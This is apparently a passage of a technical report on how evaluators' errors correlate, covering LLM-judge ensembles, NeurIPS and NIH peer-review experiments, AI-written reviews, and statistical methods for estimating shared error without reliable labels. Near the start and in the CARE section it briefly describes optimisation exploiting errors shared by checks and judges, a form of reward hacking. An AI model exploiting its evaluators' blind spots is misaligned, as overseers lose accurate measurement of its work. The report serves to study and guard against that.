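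4. Compare the mean error, the error correlation and n_eff between the two sets. Also divide the members' mean squared error by the squared error of their average, as in the table above. With 400 prompts, the 95% margin on the mean error is about a tenth of the errors' standard deviation.
5. Repeat the selection with smaller numbers of candidates, such as the first 4, 32 and 256 of the same draws. If the check's score stops rising while the ensemble's score continues to rise, further search is only exploiting errors.
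6. Compare simple features of the selected and random answers, such as length, lists, copied text and numbers. A large shift may reveal a fault that the check shares.

In reinforcement learning, evaluators compare answers from the original model with answers from the trained model, and repeat the comparison during training because the errors change as the model does. Mahmoud and colleagues did this every 25 training steps. In their medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the score on HealthBench, a separate test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

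Using the check to decide when to stop, or which ensemble to keep, makes it part of the selection. The final measurement then needs fresh prompts and, if possible, a different check. Liu and colleagues scored HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the two judges in another ensemble they trained with, so that ensemble's result had no independent check.

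## Human reviewers: why agreement is not the same as independence

Researchers who study peer review usually welcome agreement, because if two reviewers' scores for the same papers barely correlate, whether a paper is accepted depends on who happened to read it. In the design-effect formula, a higher correlation means fewer effective reviewers, but the formula uses the correlation between reviewers' errors, while studies of peer review nearly always report the correlation between their scores. Calculating the errors from the scores requires an answer key, which peer review seldom has.

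### Quality, shared error and individual error

Suppose that the score reviewer j gives to paper i has three parts:

s_ij = q_i + c_i + u_ij

Here q_i is the paper's quality, c_i is the shared error and u_ij is reviewer j's individual error. Let the three parts be independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 1.5.

Each score then has a variance of 3. Two reviewers of one paper have q and c in common, so their scores correlate at (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation: the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between papers, not between reviewers of the same paper. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation r between single reviewers into the reliability of an average of k reviewers:

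reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For four reviewers, this is 2/2.5 = 0.80. If four other reviewers from the same pool scored the same papers, the two sets of averages should correlate at 0.80.

The average of the four reviewers has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 1.5/4 = 1.875, and quality accounts for only 1/1.875, or 53%, of it. Reliability counts both quality and shared error, because another four reviewers would repeat both. The errors themselves, c + u, have a variance of 2 and correlate at 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the four reviewers have an n_eff of 4/1.75 = 2.29.

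| Variances of quality, shared error and individual error | Correlation between scores | Reliability of four reviewers | Quality's share of the average | Correlation between errors | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 53% | 0.25 | 2.29 |
| 1.5, 0, 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 4 |
| 0.3, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 16% | 0.44 | 1.71 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 62% | 0.50 | 1.60 |

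The first three committees can't be told apart from their scores alone, yet quality makes up between 16% and 80% of the average, depending on the committee. The last row shows the first committee with less individual error, as a clearer scoring guide might produce. The average becomes more accurate, but n_eff falls because averaging has less individual error to remove. A low n_eff therefore doesn't by itself indicate bad reviewing.

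Low agreement doesn't show that errors are independent either. Suppose that reviewers ignore quality and give random scores with a variance of 1.5. Their scores don't correlate at all. But all of them underrate the best papers and overrate the worst, so if quality has a variance of 1, their errors correlate at 1/2.5 = 0.4. (The shared error here is the opposite of quality, which breaks the assumption that the three parts are independent.)

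### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, reported the second. In the second experiment, the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

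| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

These experiments mainly measure individual error. In 2021 the committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion. If each committee had three reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation of about 0.31 between single reviewers, so more than two thirds of the variance in one reviewer's score was specific to that reviewer.

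Much of this error mattered only because the papers were near the threshold. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers both sets of reviews for papers with opposite decisions. The reviewers described the paper as borderline in 48% of their answers and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two committees disagreed, so an author who saw only one set of reviews would have had no sign that the decision was in doubt.

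Comparing two committees' decisions does not reveal errors that both make. Cortes and Lawrence give the example that if both committees accepted papers according to how many references they contain, their decisions would be perfectly consistent but wrong.

The study also compared review scores with citations seven years later, as an outside measure of quality. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores and citations were practically uncorrelated (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. The result for accepted papers is consistent with reviewers sharing misjudgments about which good papers will matter, but citations are a poor substitute for quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation.

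#### Errors shared within one committee

There is also a hint in the 2014 data of errors shared within one committee but not by the other. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores. The variance was 1.28 for the part common to a paper's reviewers, 0.24 for each reviewer's general leniency, and 1.27 for each reviewer's own view of the paper. Cortes and Lawrence call the common part objective quality, although it would include any shared error.

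With leniency removed, individual reviewers' scores correlate at 1.28/2.55 = 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees. But the 0.55 is a correlation between averages, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. Their simulation also overestimated agreement, predicting that a second committee would accept 63% of the first committee's choices when it actually accepted about half, though they note that a sample this small could produce that gap by chance. One possible explanation is that reviewers within each committee influenced each other, which would raise agreement within committees but not between them.

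Duplicating reviews takes a lot of work, so *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees using reviews from another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025. With three reviewers per committee, the simulation matched the disagreement rate that NeurIPS found in 2021. Any errors the original reviewers had in common are also present in the simulated committees, so the simulation can't reveal shared error either.

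### Agreement about grant applications

Reviewers of grant applications can agree even less. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) examined 43 reviewers' ratings and critiques of 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and found no agreement about quality in either. The reviewers had the same instructions, but they also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

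Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, used a larger set of reviews, in which 412 scientists each assessed three of 48 proposals. They estimated that the average overall score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 takes 12 reviewers. Both figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.08 between individual reviewers' scores. At that correlation, it would take 48 reviewers to reach the reliability of 0.80 in the worked example. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, had already argued that four reviewers, the number an NIH working group recommended, were far too few for the precision the agency required.

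All the proposals in both NIH studies had eventually won funding, some after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed in *When zero may not be zero* that agreement can vanish when proposals differ little in quality. They found reliabilities above 0.6 when they used complete sets of submissions to the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences. In the worked example, reducing the variance of quality from 1 to 0.1 makes the proposals harder to tell apart and lowers the correlation between scores from 0.50 to 0.29, while the error correlation stays at 0.25 and n_eff at 2.29.

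Comparisons between funders need similar care, because some studies report the reliability of an average rating and others report the correlation between single reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.38 to 0.55 for average ratings at the Austrian Science Fund. The underlying data, analysed in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012), contain about 2.8 ratings per proposal, so the corresponding correlation between single reviewers is only about 0.18 to 0.30.

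None of these numbers measures whether reviewers agree for good reasons. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the project's lead investigator. They suspect that reviewers may simply count publications and past grants, which would make scores reliable without making them valid. If so, the criterion with the most agreement could also have the most shared error.

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They found that reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, though most of the associations they tested were small. Here too, the reviewers could disagree less because they share knowledge or because they share a bias.

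### What discussion does to scores

Reviewers often read each other's reviews and discuss a paper before giving their final scores. If the first speaker sways everyone else, the committee's errors become more alike. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for the first speaker's influence at the ICML conference, using 1,544 papers on which reviewers had initially disagreed. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and the least favourable to join later. For the other 789, they reversed the order.

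The requests worked well enough for a fair test, because the reviewer who spoke first had given an average initial score of 4.03 in one group and 2.76 in the other, on a six-point scale. Herding would have led to more acceptances in the first group, but the conference accepted 21% of papers in that group and 25% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance.

Scores did converge. The standard deviation of each paper's scores fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the mean barely changed. Reviewers moved towards the average of their initial scores, regardless of who spoke first.

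This kind of convergence makes a committee look much more reliable without making it more accurate. Suppose each of the four reviewers in the worked example moves halfway towards the group's mean. The correlation between their scores rises from 0.50 to 0.83, and the apparent reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The average score does not change, so quality still makes up 53% of its variance. n_eff falls from 2.29 to 1.32 because each reviewer's final score is now partly based on the others' scores.

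#### Agreement within and between panels

Researchers can compare separate groups that discuss the same applications to find out whether discussion has brought reviewers closer to the truth or only to each other. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four mock panels. On each panel, three reviewers scored each application, and the whole panel then discussed the better-scoring half. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

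| | Assigned reviewers, before discussion | Assigned reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within panels | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

One application shows how the panels' scores diverged. Two panels initially gave it an average score of 3.0, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. In one panel, all three reviewers had announced a final score of 4 when the chair remarked that their concerns were serious for such a good score. All three then changed their scores to 5. The other panel's final average was 3.0.

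The fall in agreement between panels is less certain than the rise within them. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, and the gap between the panels' scores on these widened from 0.71 to 1.31 points, a change at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Other studies found no change in agreement between panels. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment with two panels and 65 applications in which discussion did not improve reliability. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study of medical care in which discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between pairs. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between committees was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

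#### When to collect verdicts

To estimate error correlation, organisers need a score from every reviewer before anyone sees another review. Using final scores instead underestimates n_eff for the committee as a source of information and overestimates reliability.

Whether the final decision should also use the first scores depends on what reviewers could learn from each other. If they all have the same information, averaging their first scores has the same effect as reviewers moving towards the mean. Discussion is more useful when one reviewer knows something decisive. Some of the opposite decisions at NeurIPS arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. In a plain average, reviewers who overlooked a false proof can outweigh the one who found it. A sensible order is to collect scores and written reasons independently, let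 reviewers discuss the facts and revise their scores, and keep both sets of scores.

### Reviews written with language models

Reviewers who never talk to each other may now consult the same language model. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list.

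At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews raised about as many problems as before (7.3 on average, compared with 7.2), but a third review added 5.46 problems that the first two had not raised, down from 6.12.

Gusev then applied a detector of machine-written text. At the 2026 and 2027 conferences, two reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more when the detector flagged both than when it flagged neither. Shared style explains little of this difference, because overlap rose by only 0.9 points when a model rewrote old human reviews from outlines of their points. Among reviews written before ChatGPT, those with the highest detector scores overlapped no more than the others.

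But a flag doesn't show whether a model wrote a review or only polished it, and reviewers who use models may differ from those who don't. Overlap also rose among unflagged pairs, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev therefore doesn't claim that language models caused the increase.

Fully automated reviews overlap much more than human reviews do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

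Part of this difference comes from the length of the lists. The AI reviewers made about four criticisms each and the people about nine. If we pair each criticism on one list with each criticism on another, two identical lists of four match on a quarter of the pairs, while two identical lists of nine match on only a ninth. After adjusting for length, the AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as the people did, rather than seven times. Replacing one human reviewer with one AI reviewer made little difference, since an AI reviewer repeated 27% of a person's criticisms and another person repeated 26%.

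It is harder to tell from real conferences whether reviews by the same model are more alike than reviews by different models, because a detector doesn't identify which model wrote a review. In a test on 58 papers, *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) found a text similarity of 0.89 to 0.97 between ChatGPT's reports on a paper's abstract and on its full text, and a slightly lower 0.85 to 0.94 between ChatGPT's and Gemini's reports. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), which found that training on machine-written reviews made a model's reviews less varied, warns that such similarity measures may capture style more than substance.

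#### From similar reviews to correlated errors

Two reviewers can make the same criticism because they both noticed a real flaw, so shared criticisms, like correlated scores, do not measure shared error. The 45 scientists who worked with Kim, Yoon and colleagues judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms to be correct. Measuring dependence would require counting how often two reviewers make the same false criticism or miss the same real flaw.

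*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. This suggests that much of the agreement among AI reviewers comes from something human reviewers don't share, which could be an error or an aspect of quality that people miss.

A large randomised trial found that banning reviewers from using language models had almost no effect on scores. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied ICML papers whose authors were willing to let reviewers use language models to understand the paper and polish the review. They randomly assigned 1,686 of these papers to a ban on all such use and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and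 26.5%.

The spread of the papers' average scores gives an indirect check on whether reviewers became more alike. With four reviewers per paper, a rise in the correlation between their scores from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the standard deviation of the averages by about 8%, if individual scores varied as much as before. The standard deviation was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy, so there was no sign of such a rise.

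However, the trial compared two policies, and many reviewers broke theirs. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it prohibited. For papers that Kim, Deng and colleagues had moved to the ban, a detector classed 59% of sampled reviews as human-written, compared with 37% for papers under the permissive policy. Because many reviewers in both groups used language models, the trial could easily have missed an effect of the models on reviewers' independence.

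## Estimating dependence when labels are missing or unreliable

Many committees have no answer key, so an error that every member makes can't be detected from the scores. Others have a key that contains mistakes, which can make members seem to err together when they don't.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab give a short proof. Write member j's score on an item as the item's true quality plus the member's error:

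r_j = q + e_j

Choose any number h for each item, as long as the h's average zero over the items. Add h to the item's quality and subtract it from every member's error:

q′ = q + h and e_j′ = e_j − h

The scores are unchanged, because q′ + e_j′ = q + e_j, but the committee's average error on the item has fallen by h. Any statistic computed from the scores therefore has the same value in both cases. If h equals the committee's average error on each item, the committee's average becomes exactly right on every item, so the scores alone can never rule out that the average is perfect.

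The same limit applies to verdicts. Suppose two judges give the same yes-or-no verdict on 880 of 1,000 items and differ on the other 120, and each judge is wrong on half of those 120. These counts don't show how many of the 880 shared verdicts are wrong.

| Shared verdicts that are wrong | Error rate of each judge | Error correlation | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | −0.06 | 2.14 |
| 40 | 10% | 0.33 | 1.50 |
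| 440 | 50% | 0.76 | 1.14 |

All three rows fit the votes equally well, so we can't tell from the votes alone which row is correct. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for panels of language models. Because the models share training data and benchmarks, the paper allows their errors to depend on each other in any way. Under that assumption, the votes give a range of answers rather than a single one.

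Assuming that shared error is unrelated to quality narrows the range. The correlation between members' errors then cannot exceed the correlation between their scores, because the scores also have quality in common. For example, four reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.5 would be equivalent to at least 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent reviewers. Getting a single number instead of a bound requires further assumptions.

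### A noisy answer key creates shared error

Now suppose there is a key, but its score for each item is off by an amount η with variance τ². Each member's measured error is then e_j − η. Every member has the same η subtracted, so if η is unrelated to the members' errors,

Cov(e_i − η, e_j − η) = Cov(e_i, e_j) + τ²

The noise in the key also adds τ² to each member's error variance, so every entry of the error covariance matrix rises by τ², exactly as it would if the members shared an error. Disagreement among the members doesn't change.

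The table shows what happens to four judges whose true errors have a variance of 1.

| Variance of the key's noise | Measured n_eff, if judges are independent | Measured n_eff, if true ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.23 |

With a key as noisy as the judges themselves, four independent judges look like 1.6.

A few wrong labels also make independent judges look correlated when their verdicts are scored as right or wrong. Suppose five judges err independently on 10% of yes-or-no items, and the answer key is wrong on a random 5%. On the items where the key is wrong, all correct judges are marked wrong. Each judge then appears to err on 14% of items (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9), and any two appear to err together on 5% (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81). The phi coefficient between two judges' apparent errors is 0.25, so the five judges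 appear to be worth only 2.5 independent ones.

A key can also hide shared error if it contains the same mistakes the judges make, as may have happened in *SynthAVE*. In the right-hand column of the table, half of each judge's error variance is shared. If the key contained exactly that shared error, subtracting the key would remove it, and the four judges would appear fully independent.

#### Correcting the noise with a second key

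Two noisy keys can do better than one. Measure member i's errors against the first key and member j's errors against the second, then take the covariance:

Cov(e_i − η₁, e_j − η₂) = Cov(e_i, e_j) − Cov(e_i, η₂) − Cov(η₁, e_j) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

If the two keys' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the last three terms are zero, leaving the true covariance. Setting i = j gives that member's true error variance. The corrected values can then go into the design-effect formula.

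Afrin and Shihab tested this by simulating four judges with an error correlation of 0.5, whose average error should have a variance of 0.625. When the noise in each key had a variance of 1, the estimated variance was 1.626 with one key and 0.623 with two.

Real keys may not meet the condition. If two human raters misread the same items, the last term of the equation is positive, and some false shared error remains. If the keys share the judges' mistakes, the two middle terms remove real shared error. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, a Llama and a Mistral, as keys for answers by a small language model. The two keys' rankings correlated at 0.42 on arithmetic problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two keys that measured the same quality with unrelated errors would correlate negatively only by chance. On open-ended prompts, the estimated quality lost by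 selecting answers with an ensemble was 4.0 points with one key and 7.3 with the other.

Keys that work in different ways, such as a software test and a human rating, are more likely to have independent errors. The correction suits numerical scores better than yes-or-no labels. A wrong yes-or-no label can only be too high when the truth is "no" and too low when it is "yes". The same holds for the judges' answers, so the errors in the key and the judges' errors are related because both depend on the truth. For such labels it is safer to have careful raters recheck a random sample of the key.

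### Dawid and Skene's model

The oldest method that works without known true labels is from Dawid and Skene (1979). In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, they estimated how often observers make mistakes in patients' records when the true answers are unknown. Their model assumes that each item has a hidden true label, and it describes each member by a table of how often they return each verdict for each true label. It also assumes that members' verdicts are independent given the true label.

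The fit alternates between guessing labels and grading members:

1. Start with the majority verdict as the guess for each item.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate how common each label is and how often each member errs.
3. Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each label on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities as the new guesses, until the results settle. Different starting points can lead to different results, so it is worth trying several.

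A simple case shows why this can work at all. Suppose both labels are equally common and judge i is right with probability p_i on either. If two judges err independently and agree on a share a_ij of items, then

2a_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns. If every pair agrees on 58% of items, each product is 0.16, so every judge must be right 70% of the time.

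If a copy of the first judge replaces the second, all three judges are still right 70% of the time, but the two copies agree on every item, while the third judge agrees with each of them on 58%. Solving the same equations now gives estimated accuracies of 100% for the copies and 58% for the third judge. In this model, accuracy is the only source of agreement, so the copies get full weight and the independent judge gets almost none.

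This makes the model a poor source for an effective number. One could use its label probabilities in place of an answer key. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, a judge who said "no" has an expected error of 0.8. But the model will assign a probability close to 1 to any unanimous verdict from a large panel of decent judges. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, and the model would probably count almost all of those 29 as correct.

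One can sometimes detect from the votes that the assumption is false, by checking whether judges agree more than the fitted model predicts. With yes-or-no verdicts, this check requires at least four judges. With three, the model has seven parameters to fit seven independent frequencies, which leaves nothing to test.

Dawid and Skene's method can be more or less accurate than a majority vote, depending on the data. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods using 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On the toxicity of online comments, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 73.5% of items and a majority vote on 69.1%. On a collection of paired chatbot replies, the method was right on only 55.1%, against 70.1% for the majority. *AGORA* (2026) proves that if true quality varies continuously instead of falling into classes, part of the error in Dawid and Skene's method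 remains however many items the judges score.

### Ising models of dependent votes

Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets, drop the assumption of conditional independence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, apply them to judges' yes-or-no votes. Let v_j be 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise. For each true label,

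P(votes | label) is proportional to exp(Σ h_j v_j + Σ W_jk v_j v_k)

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number h_j sets how readily judge j votes "yes", and the coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "yes" together. If the couplings are the same for both true labels, the best way to combine the votes is a weighted vote. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges vote "yes" together.

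Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes independence can keep failing no matter how many judges join. The following example meets the conditions of their theorem. A very large panel judges equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. When the truth is "no", 30% of judges say "yes". When the truth is "yes", 90% say "yes" on four fifths of the items, but something misleads the panel on the remaining fifth, and only 10% say "yes". Each judge is right on 70% of "no" items and 74% of "yes" items.

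A method that assumes independence uses only these individual rates. When 10% of judges say "yes", it outputs "no" with even more confidence than when 30% do. It therefore gets every misleading item wrong, or 10% of all items, and adding judges doesn't help. A method that uses the full pattern gets nearly everything right, because only a misleading "yes" item produces a 10% share of "yes" votes.

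That advantage depends on knowing the pattern, and the theorem assumes the true parameters are known. In practice, a procedure like Dawid and Skene's has to estimate the couplings from unlabelled votes. With three or four judges, the version with separate couplings for each label has more parameters than there are vote frequencies to fit, so many different sets of parameter values fit equally well. With five judges the two counts are equal, at 31 each.

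In a three-judge example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, the first judge votes "no" on an item and the other two vote "yes". The Ising model gives "yes" a probability of 3.8%, while the calculation that assumes independence gives 96.8%, even though it uses each judge's correct error rates. This case is extreme because two of the three judges are wrong more often than right, and this combination of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all the vote combinations in their table, the Ising rule would be right on 86% of items and the rule that assumes independence on 84%.

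Tests with six real judges showed larger gains:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues report similar gains with more judges on a later poster, although the simpler Ising model scored slightly higher on summaries (80.6% against 80.1%). The fitted couplings were mostly stronger between models from the same company. On toxicity, they averaged 0.44 to 0.57 within companies and 0.30 across companies. On summaries, however, the two DeepSeek models were slightly less coupled than an average pair from different companies.

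These tests measure whether the combined verdicts are right. They don't check the estimated dependence against errors counted using an answer key, so they don't directly support an effective number calculated from the couplings.

### CARE and shared confounders

CARE starts from the idea that judges' scores reflect true quality and also a few other influences, such as a liking for long answers. Zhao and colleagues call these influences confounders. The version for numerical scores works in four steps:

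1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. For normally distributed scores, a zero in this matrix means that two judges are unrelated once the other judges' scores are held fixed.
2. Split the matrix into two parts. One has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. The other has a simple structure and represents influences that affect many judges.
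3. Break the second part into separate factors, and decide which factor is quality.
4. Weight the judges according to how strongly they reflect that factor.

The identification limit applies again at step 3. By default, CARE treats the strongest common influence on the judges' scores as quality. If the judges respond more to length than to quality, CARE will measure length. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose which factor to treat as quality.

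Even a correct choice can't separate every confounder from quality. The proof that the factors are recoverable assumes that quality and each confounder affect the judges in orthogonal patterns. If higher quality raises every judge's score, an orthogonal confounder must raise some judges' scores and lower others'. A bias that raises all scores equally has the same pattern as quality, so the two merge into one factor. Averaging cannot remove this shared error, and best-of-K selection exploits it.

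In Zhao and colleagues' own tests of CARE, it had a smaller average error than every alternative on six collections with numerical scores. The largest improvement they report, 26.8%, is over a majority vote, and the improvement over a plain average on the same data was 9%. When they added fake citations to answers, CARE's combined scores moved by 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for the average.

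On classification and preference tasks, CARE's accuracy depended on which version was used. The second version, for discrete labels, sorts judges into three groups and assumes that the groups err independently once quality and the confounder are fixed. On SHP, a collection of human preferences between replies, it was right on 69.5% of pairs, compared with 62.6% for the majority vote and 54.3% for the first version. A user without labels would not know which version to trust. In Afrin and Shihab's test on arithmetic problems, CARE did no better than the plain mean.

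### Checking which errors the votes allow

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a method that makes no assumption about how errors arise. It lists every result that is consistent with the votes, where a result is the number of true a's, the number of a's the judge got right and the number of b's it got right. For ten items, 286 results are possible before anyone sees the judge's verdicts. If the judge labels four items "a" and six "b", only 35 remain, because between zero and four of the "a" verdicts can be right, and between zero and six of the "b" verdicts (5 × 7 = 35).

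When two judges disagree, the list can be short enough to prove that one of them is inadequate. Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a test of language-model judges. For each pair, a grader prefers answer a or b, or declares a tie. GPT-4 chose a 4 times, b 18 times and a tie 3 times. The creators of MT-Bench chose a 5 times, b 10 times and a tie 10 times.

Suppose we require both graders to be right on more than two thirds of each kind of item. GPT-4 chose a only 4 times, so a can be the true answer on at most 5 items. Similarly, there can be at most 4 true ties, because GPT-4 chose a tie 3 times, and at most 14 true b's, because the creators chose b 10 times. These limits add up to 23 items, but there are 25, so at least one grader must fall short whatever the correct answers are. GPT-4 was in fact right on at most one of the seven pairs that human experts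 considered ties.

Corrada-Emmanuel says this alarm would go off for any requirement above 46%, but that threshold is too low. If the correct answers were 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties, both graders could be right on at least two thirds of each kind.

Item-by-item votes narrow the list further, because two judges with identical totals could still disagree on every item. The method can also list the error correlations consistent with a pair's votes, such as the range from −0.06 to 0.76 for the two judges above. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a doubtful answer key as one more judge. An alarm then means that the key or one of the judges is inadequate, but it does not show which.

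The method never raises a false alarm if its calculations are correct and a correct answer exists for every item. But it cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes, because unanimous votes are always consistent with everyone being right.

### Planted defects

A more direct approach is to create items whose correct verdict is known. An editor can insert errors into a sound manuscript, and an engineer can put bugs into working code. Similarly, about half of the items in the summary benchmark used in the Ising experiments are artificial summaries that contain factual errors but were written to resemble correct ones.

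Planted defects show how often reviewers miss the same defects. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 planted defects. If their misses were independent, they would have about 9 in common. If they have 21 in common, the phi coefficient is (0.21 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.57, and the pair is equivalent to 1.27 independent reviewers at finding defects. The joint miss rate of 21% also estimates β, the share of defects that every reviewer misses.

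The estimate depends on how closely the planted defects resemble real ones. If planted defects are easier to find, the joint miss rate will be too low. If they are all equally hard to find, the estimate will omit the dependence that comes from some real defects being much harder than others. One remedy is to reinsert real mistakes that were found only after several reviewers had missed them, alongside ordinary ones. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which items are part of the test, and some test items should contain no defect, so that the test also detects shared false alarms.

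### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many marked fish appear in a second catch. The same calculation can estimate how many defects reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects. If the two search independently, the second reviewer presumably found half of all the defects, so there are about

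20 × 15/10 = 30

Together they found 25, which leaves about 5 undiscovered. With such small numbers, chance alone makes any total from 25 to about 36 plausible.

Reviewers rarely find defects independently, because some defects are easier to find than others. Suppose the document contains 60 defects, of which 20 are easy to find and 40 are hard. The first reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, 20 in total. The second finds 60% of the easy ones and 7.5% of the hard ones, 15 in total. Even if they search independently within each group, they will have about 10 defects in common. The estimate is again 30, half the true number, and 35 defects remain undiscovered rather than the 5 that the estimate implies.

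Capture–recapture underestimates the total number of defects when reviewers tend to find the same ones, and overestimates it when they divide the work, for instance if one checks the mathematics and the other the references. With three or more reviewers, models can account for some dependence between pairs, but they still need an assumption about the defects that nobody found. Planted defects can help test that assumption.

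### Dividing a small labelling budget

Even a few reliable labels provide information that the votes lack, and a strong language model can act as a judge to label the remaining items. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies how much this reduces the need for true labels when the aim is to measure a model's accuracy. The method averages the judge's verdicts over many items and corrects the average using the items that also have true labels. The paper proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, the method can at most halve the number of true labels needed for a given precision.

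Unanimous items are especially worth labelling, because with yes-or-no verdicts the members always agree when they are all wrong. But if people labelled only those items, every error they found would be shared by all members, so the measured correlation between members' errors would be 1.

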